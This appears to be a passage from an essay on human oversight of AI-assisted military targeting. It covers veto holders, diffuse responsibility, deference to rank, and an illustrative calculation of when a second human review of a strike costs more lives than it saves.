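Armies value unity of command, the principle that a single commander should be responsible for a task, so that subordinates do not receive conflicting orders. Of the Western doctrines that Hepworth and colleagues compare, only the British Army's lists unity of command among the principles of mission command. The researchers leave how to apply it to teams of people and machines as an open research question.

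An officer who can stop the commander's attack limits the commander's authority. But the veto holder in the hypothetical cell cannot order an attack or choose a different target, so nobody receives conflicting orders to shoot. The commander still decides the force's objectives and can move to the next target on the list. Coalition commanders already work with red card holders on similar terms.

Deadlock is a more serious problem. A commander who thinks a veto is wrong needs someone to appeal to, and that person should not be responsible for meeting the attack's deadline. Otherwise they would face the same pressure as the commander. In a fight where seconds matter, there is no time for an appeal, so one person should have full authority.

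### Whether many hands blur responsibility

When a team divides its work among five roles, each person can blame the other four, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response and military operations, Longo (2026) describes how the excuses can accumulate. Testers can say that the system met its requirements, managers that they took expert advice, and operators that the system acted by itself.

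But even before AI, targeting rarely had a single responsible person. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that to understand human control, one should first study how armed forces choose and attack targets. According to Longo's summary of Ekelhof's later work, no single person has full control at any point in the targeting cycle, even without autonomous weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out an attack.

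If control is already distributed, refusing to define the roles makes it harder to find out afterwards who knew what, and does not return control to one person. Longo suggests a chart that matches each role's responsibility to its actual ability and authority. In a sample version, engineers are responsible for how the screen shows uncertainty, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures.

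A chart of roles can still lead to unfair blame. Longo warns of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure that others caused. A veto holder would be an obvious candidate, because after any bad strike someone could ask why they had not stopped it. They should be judged only on what the evidence showed and what they had the time and power to do. The record in the role table would provide evidence to defend them as well as to fault them.

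In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares the people who use autonomous systems to dog handlers, who work with an animal they cannot fully predict but remain responsible for what it does. The comparison suits a drone crew that has trained with one system for months. It is less helpful at a headquarters where one team sets the software's thresholds, another supplies the data and a third approves the targets, because it is unclear which team is the handler.

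Santoro would extend the military's existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed good procedures would face different consequences from one who ignored a known fault. This would help prevent the strike cell from taking the blame when the real failure happened years earlier.

### Whether the veto holder would defer to rank

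A captain may have the authority to stop a general's attack but be afraid to use it. The AutoPractices toolkit rightly warns that without a culture of honest feedback, people may not report problems. It recommends such a culture, but commanders cannot create one by ordering it.

Team design can reduce some of the pressure on the veto holder. The veto holder can belong to a different chain of command, so that the approver does not write their performance reports, and can record an opinion before learning the approver's. The rules can also require the veto holder's explicit agreement before a target with an unresolved warning is attacked, so that a nervous officer's silence delays the attack instead of allowing it.

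The auditor can test this arrangement by slipping target files with known faults into the queue and counting how many the veto holder catches. Someone would have to block these test targets from reaching an aircraft. The auditor should also count the valid targets the veto holder stops.

These measures might not be enough. The red card holder at Hawija answered to another government and still accepted American assurances, although this was probably due more to a lack of evidence than to deference. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a separate veto holder will stand up to a superior over a real targeting file.

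### When a second review could cost lives

The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that requiring a person to authorise each attack gives up much of the advantage of an autonomous weapon, because human decisions can be slower and prone to mistakes. Delay can also kill people, since rockets that a force could have destroyed earlier may hit a town.

A rough calculation can help decide whether a second review is worth the delay. Suppose 5% of the targets reaching the second reviewer are wrong, the reviewer catches half of these, and each wrong strike would kill ten civilians. The review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 lives per target.

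For a rocket store, there may be a 0.1% chance that the enemy uses the rockets during the 20-minute review and kills 20 people. The delay then leads to an average of 0.02 deaths, far fewer than the review prevents. For a launcher preparing to fire, there may be a 30% chance that it kills five people in that time. The delay then leads to an average of 1.5 deaths, six times as many as the review prevents. These numbers are invented and leave out valid targets that a reviewer wrongly rejects, but a force could make similar estimates for each type of target.

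The force should therefore decide in advance when the roles may merge. If a launcher is about to fire, the approver could act alone and the auditor could review the decision within a day. The exception should depend on what the enemy is about to do, not on the force's own attack schedule.
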